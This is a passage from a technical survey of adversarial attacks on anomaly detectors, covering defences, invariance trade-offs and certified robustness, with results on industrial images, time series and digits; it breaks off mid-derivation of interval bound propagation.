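The defence APAE (Approximate Projection Autoencoder) adjusts the autoencoder's compressed code for each test input to improve the reconstruction. This might help because an autoencoder that always returned the closest point to $x$ among its possible outputs would give a stable score. Its unsquared reconstruction error would be the distance from $x$ to a fixed set, and by the triangle inequality, moving $x$ by $\epsilon$ changes that distance by at most $\epsilon$. A real autoencoder's output may be far from this closest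 point, and adjusting the code brings it nearer.

However, better reconstruction also lowers the scores of anomalies. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025) tested APAE on ten image datasets with attacks in both directions. APAE's average AUROC fell from 65.4% to 9.9%. This test was harder than the original one by Goodge and colleagues, who had not evaluated the method on images.

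The usual attack in such tests is projected gradient descent (PGD), adapted to the score. Starting from a point $x_0$ in the ball around the original image $x$, each step computes how the score depends on every pixel and moves all the pixels slightly in the harmful direction:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\big(x_k + y\,\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla s(x_k))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $y$ is $+1$ for a normal image, whose score the attack tries to raise, and $-1$ for an anomaly, whose score it tries to lower. The projection $\Pi$ moves the image back into the ball if a step takes it outside. The worst change to one image does not depend on the others, so the tester can attack each image separately and then compute AUROC from the new scores. As with robust accuracy, the result is only an upper bound on the worst-case value, while certified AUROC is a proven lower bound.

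Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, ran this attack on normal images only, on outliers only and on both. The table shows AUROC for two detectors with CIFAR-100 as the normal data and a budget of 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$. Both detectors were trained using outlier images. ATOM was designed to withstand attacks on outliers only, and ATD (Adversarially Trained Discriminator) comes from this paper.

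| Detector | No attack | Normal images attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 92.5% | 8.9% | 72.8% | 8.5% |
| ATD | 87.7% | 73.4% | 73.9% | 55.3% |

The two detectors look about equally robust if the opponent can only hide outliers, but ATOM's weakness appears once the opponent can also change normal images.

Attacking both normal and anomalous images can reverse rankings that neither attack could reverse alone. Azizmalayeri and colleagues describe it as effectively doubling the budget. On the number line with budget 1.25, raising only the normal scores takes them to 2.25 at most, still below the anomalies' score of 3. Lowering only the anomalies' scores takes them to 1.75, still above the highest normal score of 1. AUROC stays at 1 in both cases. When the opponent does both, an anomaly at 1.75 outranks a normal input at $|x| + 1.25$ only if $|x| < 0.5$,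 so AUROC falls to 0.5.

With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the two-sided attack reduced the AUROC of a detector based on a vision transformer from 99.5% to 0.0%. Under the same attack, the best earlier defence in the comparison had an AUROC of 41.5%. All of these detectors did worse than a collapsed detector, which gives every input the same score and so has an AUROC of 50% under any attack.

The attack must also target the detection score rather than the classifier's label. OSAD, one of the earlier defences, had been evaluated with attacks on the label. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that its detection AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 81.3% under such attacks but 54.4% under attacks on the detection score.

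An attacker does not always need access to the exact score. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) covers three detectors that identify AI-generated images by how well an autoencoder reconstructs them. Its attack targets the autoencoder without using any of the detectors, and the same altered images work against all three. AUROC generally fell to 50% or below at a perturbation budget of 3/255 or 4/255. These detectors do not learn from normal data, so the result is evidence about reconstruction scores, not about one-class training.

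### Why adversarial training needs anomalies

Adversarial training works for classifiers because every class has labelled examples to attack. A detector needs low scores around normal inputs and high scores around anomalies. In simplified form, its training problem is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(X^+)} s_\theta(x')\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x' \in B_\epsilon(X^-)} s_\theta(x')\Big]$$

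where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. If the training data are all normal, there is nothing from which to compute the second term. For a score that cannot be negative, a detector that always outputs zero minimises what remains.

A detector that avoids collapse can still miss an anomaly that has been changed slightly. Suppose training on the number line produces the score $|x|$ everywhere except in a narrow dip to zero at $x = 2.7$. With budget 0.5, attacks on normal inputs reach only the interval from $-1.5$ to 1.5, so adversarial training never covers the dip. An opponent can move an anomaly from 3 to 2.7, where its score is zero and the detector misses it.

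Adversarial training on normal data can still help. *ARAE* (2020) applies it to an autoencoder to improve detection on both unchanged and attacked images. An ordinary autoencoder may rely on fine detail that helps it rebuild any image, normal or not. A comparison autoencoder trained only on handwritten 8s rebuilt a 1 perfectly, while the adversarially trained one did not.

Adversarial training helps modern detectors of industrial defects much less. In *PatchGuard*, Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained several of these detectors and attacked them with a budget of 8/255. One was PatchCore, which compares small regions of an image with stored regions from normal images. On MVTec AD, a set of product and material photographs in 15 categories, adversarial training raised PatchCore's AUROC under attack from 3.9% to 14.3% and lowered its clean AUROC from 99.1% to 92.3%.

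Azizmalayeri and colleagues' ATD supplies the missing outliers with food photographs and with artificial outliers from a generator network that learns to imitate the features of normal images. In a two-dimensional toy version, attacking normal points during training widened the margin around them, while attacking the outliers tightened the boundary. The detector must therefore trade some protection against false alarms for protection against missed anomalies, at least where the two groups lie close together.

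There are few suitable outliers to borrow for medical images and factory photographs. Mirzaei and colleagues add that borrowed outliers need filtering, since some may be normal, and that they can bias a detector towards the particular anomalies they contain. *ROAST* instead uses simulated attacks on patients' glucose records as outliers. For images, the main alternative is to create pseudo-anomalies by deliberately damaging normal examples.

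### Making pseudo-anomalies

Mirzaei and colleagues' method, COBRA, works in five steps.

1. Distort every normal training image in several severe ways, for example by shuffling its tiles, pasting in patches or blurring it heavily. Train a network to recognise which distortion produced each result.
2. Take that network's internal features for the normal images and fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to them. The mixture gives any image a likelihood of being normal. Set a cut-off that only 5% of the normal images fall below.
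3. Apply at least two random distortions to a normal image. If the likelihood of the result is still above the cut-off, it may look normal, so try again.
4. Train a second network on the normal images and their distorted counterparts. During each training step, search for small changes to both kinds of image that make the loss as large as possible, then adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the changed and unchanged images.
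5. Score a test image by its similarity to the closest normal training image, with a minus sign so that unfamiliar images score high.

The cut-off in step 3 matters because a distortion does not always create an anomaly. A rotated photograph of a tile can still show a good tile, and training a detector to flag it would cause false alarms.

The loss in step 4 is a form of contrastive learning. The standard version makes two lightly altered copies of each image, pulls their features together and pushes the features of different images apart. In anomaly detection this has an unwanted side effect, since it also pushes normal images away from each other. COBRA therefore adds a term for the distorted counterpart. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the features of the two light copies and $\bar z$ those of the counterpart, the loss for $z_1$ is

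$$-\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(z_1,z_2)/\kappa} - e^{\text{sim}(z_1,\bar z)/\kappa}}{\sum_k e^{\text{sim}(z_1,z_k)/\kappa}}$$

where sim is cosine similarity, $\kappa$ is a constant and the sum runs over the second copy and the other images in the batch. The loss falls when $z_1$ moves towards $z_2$ and away from $\bar z$. The other normal images are still in the denominator, so the new term offsets the unwanted repulsion without removing it. A second loss trains the network to classify images as normal or distorted.

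PatchGuard, the method of Nafez and colleagues, damages only a small part of the object in an image and records where the damage is. To find the object, it first uses a pretrained network to map the regions that most affect that network's classification, once for the original image and once for each of several lightly altered copies. It then multiplies the maps together, which leaves high values only where every map has them, usually on the object and not the background.

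The program then picks a random point in that region and centres a tilted rectangle on it, with sides between 5% and 30% of the image's width and height. It applies severe distortions only inside the rectangle, so the rest of the picture stays normal and the exact location of the pseudo-anomaly is known.

A vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to each other, gives each patch an anomaly score. During training, a patch counts as anomalous if more than 5% of its pixels are in the damaged area. The image's score is the average of its highest patch scores. As in COBRA, each training step attacks both the normal images and the pseudo-anomalies.

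PatchGuard's loss also has a term that encourages each patch to draw information from many others. Nafez and colleagues argue mathematically that this makes attacks harder, but their inequality gives an upper bound on the size of the input change an attack needs, and a guarantee would require a lower bound. The experimental evidence is better. On MVTec AD, adding the term raised AUROC under attack from 60.7% to 71.1% and lowered clean AUROC from 89.3% to 88.1%.

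### Attack results on industrial photographs

Both methods train a network on a full set of normal images. Many users instead take a large pretrained network and give it only a few normal examples. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) studies detectors built on DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network whose weights stay fixed. These detectors store the features of every patch in the normal examples. A test patch gets a high score if its features are far from the nearest stored ones, and the image's score is the mean of the highest 1% of patch scores.

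Finding the nearest neighbour gives poor gradients for an attack, because the nearest neighbour can change at every step. Khan and Krawczyk trained a small network to predict the distance and ran PGD through that instead. Their defence shifts the image by a few pixels in several ways and takes the median score for each patch, which disrupts changes that depend on exact patch boundaries. It also passes the features through a small network trained to turn attacked features back into clean ones.

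All results below are AUROC scores on MVTec AD, with attacks on both normal and anomalous images. Mirzaei and colleagues ran the tests at 2/255, Nafez and colleagues the 1,000-step tests at 8/255, and Khan and Krawczyk the DINOv2 tests with four normal examples per category.

| Detector | Attack | $\ell_\infty$ budget | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | PGD, 1,000 steps | 2/255 | 99.1% | 7.2% |
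| COBRA | PGD, 1,000 steps | 2/255 | 89.1% | 75.1% |
| PatchCore | PGD, 1,000 steps | 8/255 | 99.1% | 3.9% |
| PatchGuard | PGD, 1,000 steps | 8/255 | 88.1% | 71.1% |
| DINOv2, no defence | PGD, 20 steps | 8/255 | 97.5% | 25.8% |
| DINOv2, defended | PGD, 20 steps | 8/255 | 97.7% | 76.2% |
| DINOv2, defended | PGD adapted to the defence | 8/255 | 97.7% | 67.1% |

COBRA and PatchGuard have similar results, but PatchGuard was tested against attacks with a budget four times as large. Both score about ten points lower than PatchCore in AUROC on clean images, which is a poor trade-off for a factory where nobody is likely to tamper with the images.

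Some of COBRA's figures can't be true worst cases. Its AUROC rose under attack from 60.7% to 84.9% on photographs of carpet and from 92.8% to 96.4% on handwritten digits. An opponent can always leave an image unchanged, so a worst-case attack cannot raise AUROC. Either the attack failed on these data or the figures are wrong. Replacing the carpet result with its clean value would lower the MVTec AD average from 75.1% to 73.5%, so the overall finding does not depend on the carpet result. COBRA also failed in some cases that its averages don't show, such as photographs of screws, where its AUROC under attack was 36.4%.

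Much of COBRA's robustness comes from its pseudo-anomalies. Without them, its AUROC on MVTec AD, a set of industrial images, was 57.6% on clean inputs and 10.8% under attack. The difference was smaller on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, where the AUROC under attack was 71.7% without pseudo-anomalies and 89.6% with the full method. Training without pseudo-anomalies can thus give considerable robustness on simple images, even though it fails on industrial ones.

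Performance under attack also depends on the kind of pseudo-anomaly. When Mirzaei and colleagues replaced COBRA's distortions with simple rotations, AUROC under attack on MVTec AD fell to 12.9%, but on ImageNet rotations did slightly better than the distortions, 58.2% against 57.0%. In PatchGuard, four alternative ways of damaging the images gave between 60.3% and 66.5% on MVTec AD.

Artificial anomalies alone are not enough to make a detector robust. GLASS, an earlier detector that also trains on them, had an AUROC of only 26.7% under attack after Nafez and colleagues adversarially trained it. They attribute such failures to artificial damage placed without regard to where the object is, or to the lack of exact location labels. Other differences between the detectors could also contribute.

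For the few-shot detector, 67.1% is a better estimate of robustness than 76.2%, because the adapted attack takes the defence into account. Even 67.1% may be too high. When Khan and Krawczyk attack an anomalous image, they lower the scores of its defective patches but raise those of its normal patches. This is a sensible way to disrupt how the detector locates defects, but it can raise the image's overall score, which makes the anomaly easier to detect. An attack designed only to change the image's score might reduce the 67.1% further.

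The few-shot defence was also less effective than PatchGuard on two other datasets. On VisA, another set of product photographs, its AUROC under the 20-step attack was 61.8%, compared with 75.8% for PatchGuard when Khan and Krawczyk ran it themselves. On MPDD, the figures were 59.4% and 70.6%.

### Time series and random corruption

Time-series detectors are vulnerable to the same kinds of attack. *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) reports that PGD and its one-step version, the fast gradient sign method, reduced the performance of leading detectors to as little as 0%.

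Hojjati and Armanfard's ARTA aims to make time-series detectors more stable by training two networks against each other. One produces a mask $M$ with a value between 0 and 1 for each of $T$ moments in the series $X$. The mask mixes the original readings with a neutral baseline $B$, the average for each sensor:

$$\tilde X = M \odot X + (1-M) \odot B$$

The first network is trained to raise the anomaly score of $\tilde X$, with a penalty on the sum of the mask values. The detector is trained to keep the scores of both $X$ and $\tilde X$ low. All the training data are normal, so this protects only against false alarms. A mask value of 1 keeps the original reading, so the penalty favours replacing most of the series, even though Hojjati and Armanfard describe the intended changes as small and local.

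They prove that if an opponent changes each reading by at most $\epsilon$, and the score has Lipschitz constant $L$ in the $\ell_1$ distance (the sum of all the changes), the score of the masked series changes by at most

$$L\,\epsilon\,\|M\|_1$$

where $\|M\|_1$ is the sum of the mask values and $L$ absorbs a factor for the number of sensors. A mask with few large values therefore gives a tight bound. In use, however, the detector receives the whole series without a mask. That is the same as setting every mask value to 1, which makes the bound $L\epsilon T$, so the sparse mask gives no additional guarantee.

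ARTA's robustness tests use random corruption, not worst-case attacks. One test replaces between 1% and 20% of the readings with extreme values. Another adds noise correlated over time, as when a sensor slowly drifts, and a third adds ordinary Gaussian noise. In the first two tests, ARTA's performance declined more slowly than that of three other detectors. The measure was VUS-PR, which is based on precision and recall and allows some leeway about when an anomaly starts and ends, so the results are not comparable with the AUROC figures above.

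Training with ARTA improved detection on uncorrupted data. On CATSv2, one of ten test datasets, the detector's VUS-PR was 0.31 with the full method and 0.08 without the mask network. This supports using ARTA to train detectors for noisy sensors, but it doesn't show how those detectors would perform against an attacker.

A detector that catches most random corruption can still have serious weaknesses. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (2026) examines a detector for a hydraulic system whose sensors also feed other prediction tasks. The detector flags 82.8% of random changes to a single sensor's scale or offset, with a false alarm rate of 3.18%. But an audit of groups of one to four sensors found that the detector was "first-order blind" for 64.7% of the combinations of task and sensor group, meaning that a small coordinated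 change could affect the task while leaving the detector's internal measurements unchanged, to a first approximation.

Part of the contrast comes from letting the opponent control more sensors. Each sensor adds two controls, scale and offset, so four sensors give eight. If the detector summarises its readings in only four numbers, some combination of the eight controls must be blind, meaning that it leaves all four numbers unchanged to first order. With summaries that small, at least 98.9% of the combinations were blind. A version that used all 85 available numbers had no blind combinations.

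## When a small change should change the verdict

The attack results above depend on the assumption that no change within the budget turns a normal input into an anomaly, or the reverse. This assumption is reasonable for faint sensor noise. But a hairline scratch on an object also changes its photograph only slightly, and a detector should react to it.

The argument that invariance can be harmful runs as follows:

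1. A detector that is robust at budget $\epsilon$ gives a normal input and everything within $\epsilon$ of it the same verdict, "normal".
2. Some anomalies lie within $\epsilon$ of a normal input.
3. The right verdict on those inputs is "anomaly".

The robust detector therefore misses them. The first and third premises are true by definition, so the argument is sound only if the second is true, which depends on the metric.

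In a grey image of 256 by 256 pixels with values from 0 to 1, a scratch 100 pixels long and one pixel wide that darkens each pixel by 0.5 moves the image by $0.5 \times \sqrt{100} = 5$ in Euclidean distance. Brightening the whole image by 8/255, which few people would notice, moves it by about 8. A detector that ignores every Euclidean change up to 8 therefore ignores the scratch. In $\ell_\infty$ distance, the scratch is much larger than the brightening, 0.5 against 0.03, but a scratch that darkened the pixels by only 7 grey levels out of 255 would fall within a limit of 8/255.

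Faint and tiny defects occur in practice. *Towards High-Resolution Industrial Image Anomaly Detection* (2025) uses two sets of factory photographs, Real-IAD and MVTec AD 2, because they contain subtle defects that cover very little of the image. Some defects in MVTec AD 2 also have low contrast.

### Invariance-based adversarial examples

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) introduced a name for inputs that exploit this weakness. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, added a budget. Let $y(x)$ be the true label of $x$, and start from an input that the model $f$ classifies correctly. An invariance-based adversarial example is an input $x'$ with

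$$\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon, \qquad f(x') = f(x), \qquad y(x') \ne y(x)$$

The model gives the same answer for $x$ and $x'$, even though the small change between them has changed the true label. The new input must have a recognisable label, so an unreadable smudge does not count. Such an input is a failure only under the error-region definition. For a detector, $x$ is a normal image, $x'$ is the same image with a defect, and both scores fall below the threshold.

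The more familiar adversarial example, which Tramèr and colleagues call sensitivity-based, is the opposite mistake: the answer changes although the true label does not. To show how the two conflict, they define the smallest change that alters the true label:

$$\epsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : y(x+\Delta) \ne y(x)\}$$

A model that gives the same answer for all changes up to a budget above $\epsilon^*(x)$ must have an invariance-based example near $x$. If the budget is below $\epsilon^*(x)$, the model may still change its answer under larger changes, even harmless ones. For example, a model that is robust at a Euclidean budget of 6 must give the wrong verdict on the scratch, while a model that is robust only up to 4 may still change its verdict on the brightened picture.

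Too large a budget guarantees an error, but with too small a budget a model may still happen to withstand the brightening and avoid one.

### Changing what people see in a digit

Tramèr and colleagues looked for invariance-based examples in MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. For each of 100 test images, their program rotated, shifted and resized training images of other digits until it found a close match, then moved the test image towards it as far as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

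With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% of images and the hand edits on 88%. With a budget of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% and the hand edits on 26%.

Several networks were then compared with the people's new labels. On the program's successful images at 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at the same budget never did. These percentages come from a few dozen images at most, but every robust model in the comparison did worse than the ordinary one.

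One of the networks was proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images under any change up to 0.4. Its answers matched people's on 63% of the program's 100 images and on 12% of the handmade ones, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label, which people no longer thought was right.

A budget of 0.4 is very large, since at 0.5 an opponent can turn any picture into a uniform grey square. But the problem also occurs at smaller budgets. When Tramèr and colleagues trained networks at a range of budgets, vulnerability to the invariance-based images grew with the training budget, and even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 were more vulnerable than an ordinary network.

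Smaller budgets can also alter true labels. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people CIFAR-10 images attacked at the standard budget of 8/255. From this small study, they estimated that the original label no longer fits about 10% of attacked images, so people would score about 90% against the original labels. Part of the risk that RobustBench measures at this budget therefore probably comes from images whose original labels no longer fit.

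Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal excessive invariance because test images rarely lie near the true boundary. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 and remains useful under large perturbations, but it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. A classifier can rely on such a feature and still classify most test images correctly.

One-class training offers even less protection, because there are no examples from other classes to limit how far the normal region can spread.

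Adding random rotations and shifts to adversarial training made the MNIST networks agree with people more often, though networks trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an ordinary network. Three years later, *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reported that no method yet improved resistance to invariance-based examples while preserving resistance to the usual adversarial examples.

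### The $2\epsilon$ separation condition

How far from the normal data must anomalies lie before a detector can be both robust and correct? Suppose a detector has zero corrupted-instance risk at budget $\epsilon$, meaning that no allowed change to any normal or anomalous input leads to a wrong verdict. Take a normal input $x^+$ and an anomaly $x^-$ less than $2\epsilon$ apart. Their midpoint is within $\epsilon$ of both. The detector must not flag the midpoint, because an opponent could move $x^+$ there, but it must flag it, because an opponent could also move $x^-$ there. No detector can do both, so

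$$\|x^+ - x^-\| \ge 2\epsilon \quad \text{for every normal } x^+ \text{ and anomalous } x^-$$

*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) gives this condition for any two classes. The condition limits every possible detector, no matter how much data or computing power the designer has.

The converse nearly holds. If every anomaly is more than $2\epsilon$ from every normal input, a detector can score each input by its distance to the nearest possible normal input and flag scores above $\epsilon$. An altered normal input scores at most $\epsilon$, and an altered anomaly scores more than $2\epsilon - \epsilon = \epsilon$, so the detector makes no errors. Computing this score exactly would require knowing all possible normal inputs, which nobody does in practice.

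If the number line also has an anomaly at 1.3, the nearest normal input is at 1, so the gap is 0.3 and the largest workable budget is 0.15. At a budget of 0.1, normal scores are at most 1.1 and the anomaly's score is at least 1.2, so a threshold can separate them.

At a budget of 0.2 the ranges overlap, because a normal input can reach 1.2 and the anomaly can fall to 1.1. To be sure of catching the anomaly, the designer must set the threshold just below 1.1, which lets an opponent cause false alarms on about 10% of normal inputs, those with $|x| > 0.9$. A threshold of 1.2 prevents the false alarms but lets the opponent hide the anomaly every time. If the opponent could only alter anomalies, a threshold of 1 would work for any budget below 0.3.

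When the gap is too small, Pydi and Jog also give the lowest adversarial risk that any detector can reach. If normal and anomalous inputs are equally common, it is

$$R^*_\epsilon = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - D_\epsilon\big)$$

To find $D_\epsilon$, we match the normal inputs with the anomalies so that as many pairs as possible are within $2\epsilon$ of each other. $D_\epsilon$ is the share of pairs that remain further apart. If the budget is 0.2 and the only anomaly is 1.3, the normal inputs within 0.4 of it are those between 0.9 and 1, which make up 5% of all normal inputs. So $D_\epsilon = 0.95$ and the lowest possible risk is 2.5%. A detector that flags everything from 1.1 upwards achieves this risk.

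With the formula for equal frequencies, a detector can't get a low risk merely because anomalies are rare. If one input in a thousand is anomalous, a collapsed detector that never raises an alarm has a corrupted-instance risk of only 0.1%, whatever the budget. Yet it misses every anomaly, and the anomalies within the budget of a normal input are invariance-based examples.

### A defence that erases defects

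Detectors can be too invariant even when the distances would allow a better result. Cao, Lin and Chen (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, tried DiffPure, a defence from image classification. It adds random noise to an image, then restores the image with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. This is meant to remove an attacker's changes along with the noise.

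They placed DiffPure in front of CFA, a detector of industrial defects. The table shows average AUROC on MVTec AD, with attacks on both normal and anomalous images at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255. More diffusion steps add more noise.

| DiffPure steps | Clean AUROC | Attacked AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 93.2% | 22.7% |
| 25 | 89.6% | 42.4% |
| 100 | 78.7% | 53.2% |
| 300 | 63.0% | 49.6% |

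Heavier purification removed more of the attack at first, but it also repaired the defects before the image reached the detector. No setting did much better than chance under attack.

Cao and colleagues then dropped the separate detector and used the difference between the image and its restored version as the score, so erasing a defect now raises the score. This method, AdvRAD, reached an average AUROC of 93.9% on clean images and 81.1% under attack, so most of the conflict came from the first design. Some categories were much weaker under attack, such as pills, at 39.0%. On VisA, an attack that accounted for the method's randomness lowered the average from 81.3% to 73.9%.

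### Anomalies that an autoencoder can rebuild

AdvRAD works only if its model fails to reproduce defects. Autoencoders rely on the same assumption. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that this assumption can fail even for anomalies far from all the training data.

The mechanism is easiest to see in principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the $d$ directions in which the training data vary most and projects each input onto the flat surface they span. Let the columns of $V$ be those directions, at right angles and of length 1, so that $V^\top V = I$. PCA rebuilds a row vector $a$ as $aVV^\top$. Any point on the surface has the form $a = cV^\top$, and so

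$$aVV^\top = cV^\top V V^\top = cV^\top = a$$

The reconstruction is perfect, and since $c$ can have any length, $a$ can be arbitrarily far from the data. For example, if the normal data lie on the diagonal between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, PCA with one component also reconstructs $(100,100)$ without error.

A fully trained linear autoencoder learns the same surface. Many nonlinear ones use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Far enough from the data, moving further out no longer switches any unit on or off, so the network acts like a linear one and its surface of good reconstructions can continue outwards. Sigmoid units level off, which limits this problem, but in one test they produced low errors in the gap between two clusters of normal data.

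None of this violates score stability. The unsquared PCA error is the distance to a fixed surface, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, yet $(100,100)$ scores zero. A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the score can rise as an input moves away from the normal data, but does not require the score to rise at all.

Bouman and Heskes found the same failure in an image autoencoder trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7. Each code had only two numbers, so they could search a grid of codes and decode the ones with low error. One decoded image resembled none of the three digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. For a network trained on 0 and 1, a mixture of the two digits had an error of 0.022, while every training image had an error of at least 1.61.

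These anomalies came from a deliberate search, and the failure did not appear for every choice of digits or random starting weights. In one case the low-error region contained only a slanted 1, which is arguably normal. A user cannot tell from normal data alone whether their network has this failure.

Unwanted reconstruction does not require such a search. In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) trained a variational autoencoder, which learns a distribution over codes, on sharp photographs. Its mean squared reconstruction error was about nine times smaller on strongly blurred photographs than on sharp ones, because blurring removes the fine detail that this network reproduces badly. Its average AUROC across seven blur settings was 13.3%, far worse than guessing.

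They trace many such failures to normal data that forms several groups. Suppose one group lies along the horizontal axis and another along the vertical axis. A linear autoencoder that reconstructs both must also reconstruct every sum of their points, and so the entire plane. Only a nonlinear network can reconstruct the two lines and reject the rest, and training for low error on normal data does not ensure that it will. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025), which concerns particle physics, therefore proposes training the network so that its error rises as the density of the training data falls.

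### Would a better metric remove the conflict?

The problem arises because a scratch is a smaller change than a shift in brightness under the chosen metric, so a natural fix is to choose another metric or a different set of allowed changes. In principle, this can work. For example, if the distance between two inputs is 0 when they have the same true label and 1 otherwise, no small change alters the true label, but computing that distance requires already knowing the labels.

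Suppose a metric always puts inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a metric is as hard as solving the original task. With that metric, one example of each class is enough to classify every input, because the nearest example always has the right label. The theorem only covers perfect metrics, so an imperfect one could still remove much of the conflict.

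Knowing the structure of a task can settle whether a small change should alter the correct answer, as Dong and Qin (2026) found in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* for neural networks that compute minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a graph. Attaching new points through a single link never changes which original links belong to the tree, but attaching them through two links can remove one original link from it.

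Training a model to ignore single-link attachments reduced its mistakes on them from 2.91% of cases to between 0.52% and 2.02%, depending on the method. It also reduced how often the model responded to two-link attachments that did change the answer, from 97.6% to between 66.0% and 79.0%. Accuracy on unaltered inputs hardly changed, and neither did the response to changed costs within the original network, so testing only these would not have revealed the damage. When Dong and Qin instead ran the ordinary model separately on parts of the network that provably cannot affect each other, it made no observed mistakes on single-link attachments and remained as responsive as before.

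Manufacturers have no comparable theorem about which changes leave a product free of defects. Rotation is harmless for a loose screw on a conveyor belt but a defect in a component soldered to a circuit board. A pale patch in an image may be glare or bleached material. To declare a change harmless, the detector's designer must know that no relevant anomaly looks like it.

Pseudo-anomalies raise a related problem. *Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) notes that the settings used to create them can determine whether detection succeeds, but no labelled anomalies are available during training to guide the choice of settings.

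However, the designer may not need to know the anomalies in detail. Yamaç and colleagues trained an autoencoder to restore artificially damaged photographs and penalised it for reproducing the damage. The training damage was only blur, noise, resampling and compression, but average AUROC was 94.6% for rain and 96.7% for underwater distortion. An ordinary autoencoder scored 44.0% and 29.5%. Their mathematical guarantee covers only damage close to that used in training, and all the test anomalies were forms of poor image quality, so the result is limited evidence that the method would detect a defect such as a missing screw.

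Even a few known defects can show that a budget is too large. If a faint scratch darkens pixels by 10 grey levels, the scratched and unscratched images are 10/255 apart in $\ell_\infty$, so by the separation condition no detector can achieve zero risk at a budget above 5/255. The PatchGuard tests use a budget of 8/255, at which no detector could classify both images correctly under every allowed change.

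## Certified robustness for classifiers and for anomaly scores

A certificate is a radius around one input, computed from the model, within which no change to the input can alter the model's answer. A failed attack gives no such guarantee, because a better attack might still succeed.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on the subject, call $C > 0$ a certificate for a classifier $f$ at the input $x$ if

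$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } d(x,x') \le C$$

This condition does not include the true label, so a certificate guarantees that the classifier's answer is constant but not that it is correct. If the classifier is wrong at $x$, it provably gives the same wrong answer throughout the ball. The condition also does not account for changes in the true label inside the ball, which is how the MNIST network with proofs for 87% of test images could agree with people on only 12% of the handmade digits.

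Certified robust accuracy uses labelled test data to account for correctness as well as robustness. At budget $\epsilon$, it is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which it has a certificate of at least $\epsilon$. This share is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy.

Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are independent. A network may be hard to fool even if nobody can prove that it is. For a linear classifier, an exact formula gives the distance from an input to the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

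### Three ways to certify a classifier

The simplest certificate uses a Lipschitz constant. Let $F_i(x)$ be the classifier's score for label $i$, and suppose the vector of scores moves by at most $L$ per unit of Euclidean change in the input. The runner-up catches the leading label $y$ most cheaply if the leader drops by half the gap and the runner-up rises by half. This moves the score vector by the gap divided by $\sqrt 2$, so a valid certificate is

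$$C(x) = \frac{F_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} F_j(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

With a gap of 2 and $L = 1$ the radius is 1.41. With the same gap and $L = 100$ it is 0.014.

A small valid $L$ is hard to find. The usual bound is the product of the layers' constants. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector, and a ReLU's is 1. Ten layers with a constant of 3 each give a bound of $3^{10} = 59{,}049$. The true constant may be far smaller, because successive layers need not stretch the same directions most.

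Designers therefore build networks from layers whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, for example by keeping every weight matrix orthogonal, so that it preserves lengths. Some methods penalize departures from orthogonality, which enforces the constraint only approximately. Others compute the matrix from unconstrained parameters $\theta$ by a formula such as $\exp(\theta - \theta^\top)$, which is always orthogonal. One run of the network then gives both the label and its certificate. Training must also widen the gap between the scores, or the certificates will be valid but close to zero.

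Interval bound propagation instead follows a whole box of inputs through the network. Suppose the values entering a layer lie between lower bounds $l$ and upper bounds $u$. If the layer has weights $W$ and biases $b$, its outputs lie between

$$l' = \text{ReLU}(W^+ l + W^- u + b) \qquad \text{and} \qquad u' = \text{ReLU}(W^+ u + W^- l + b)$$

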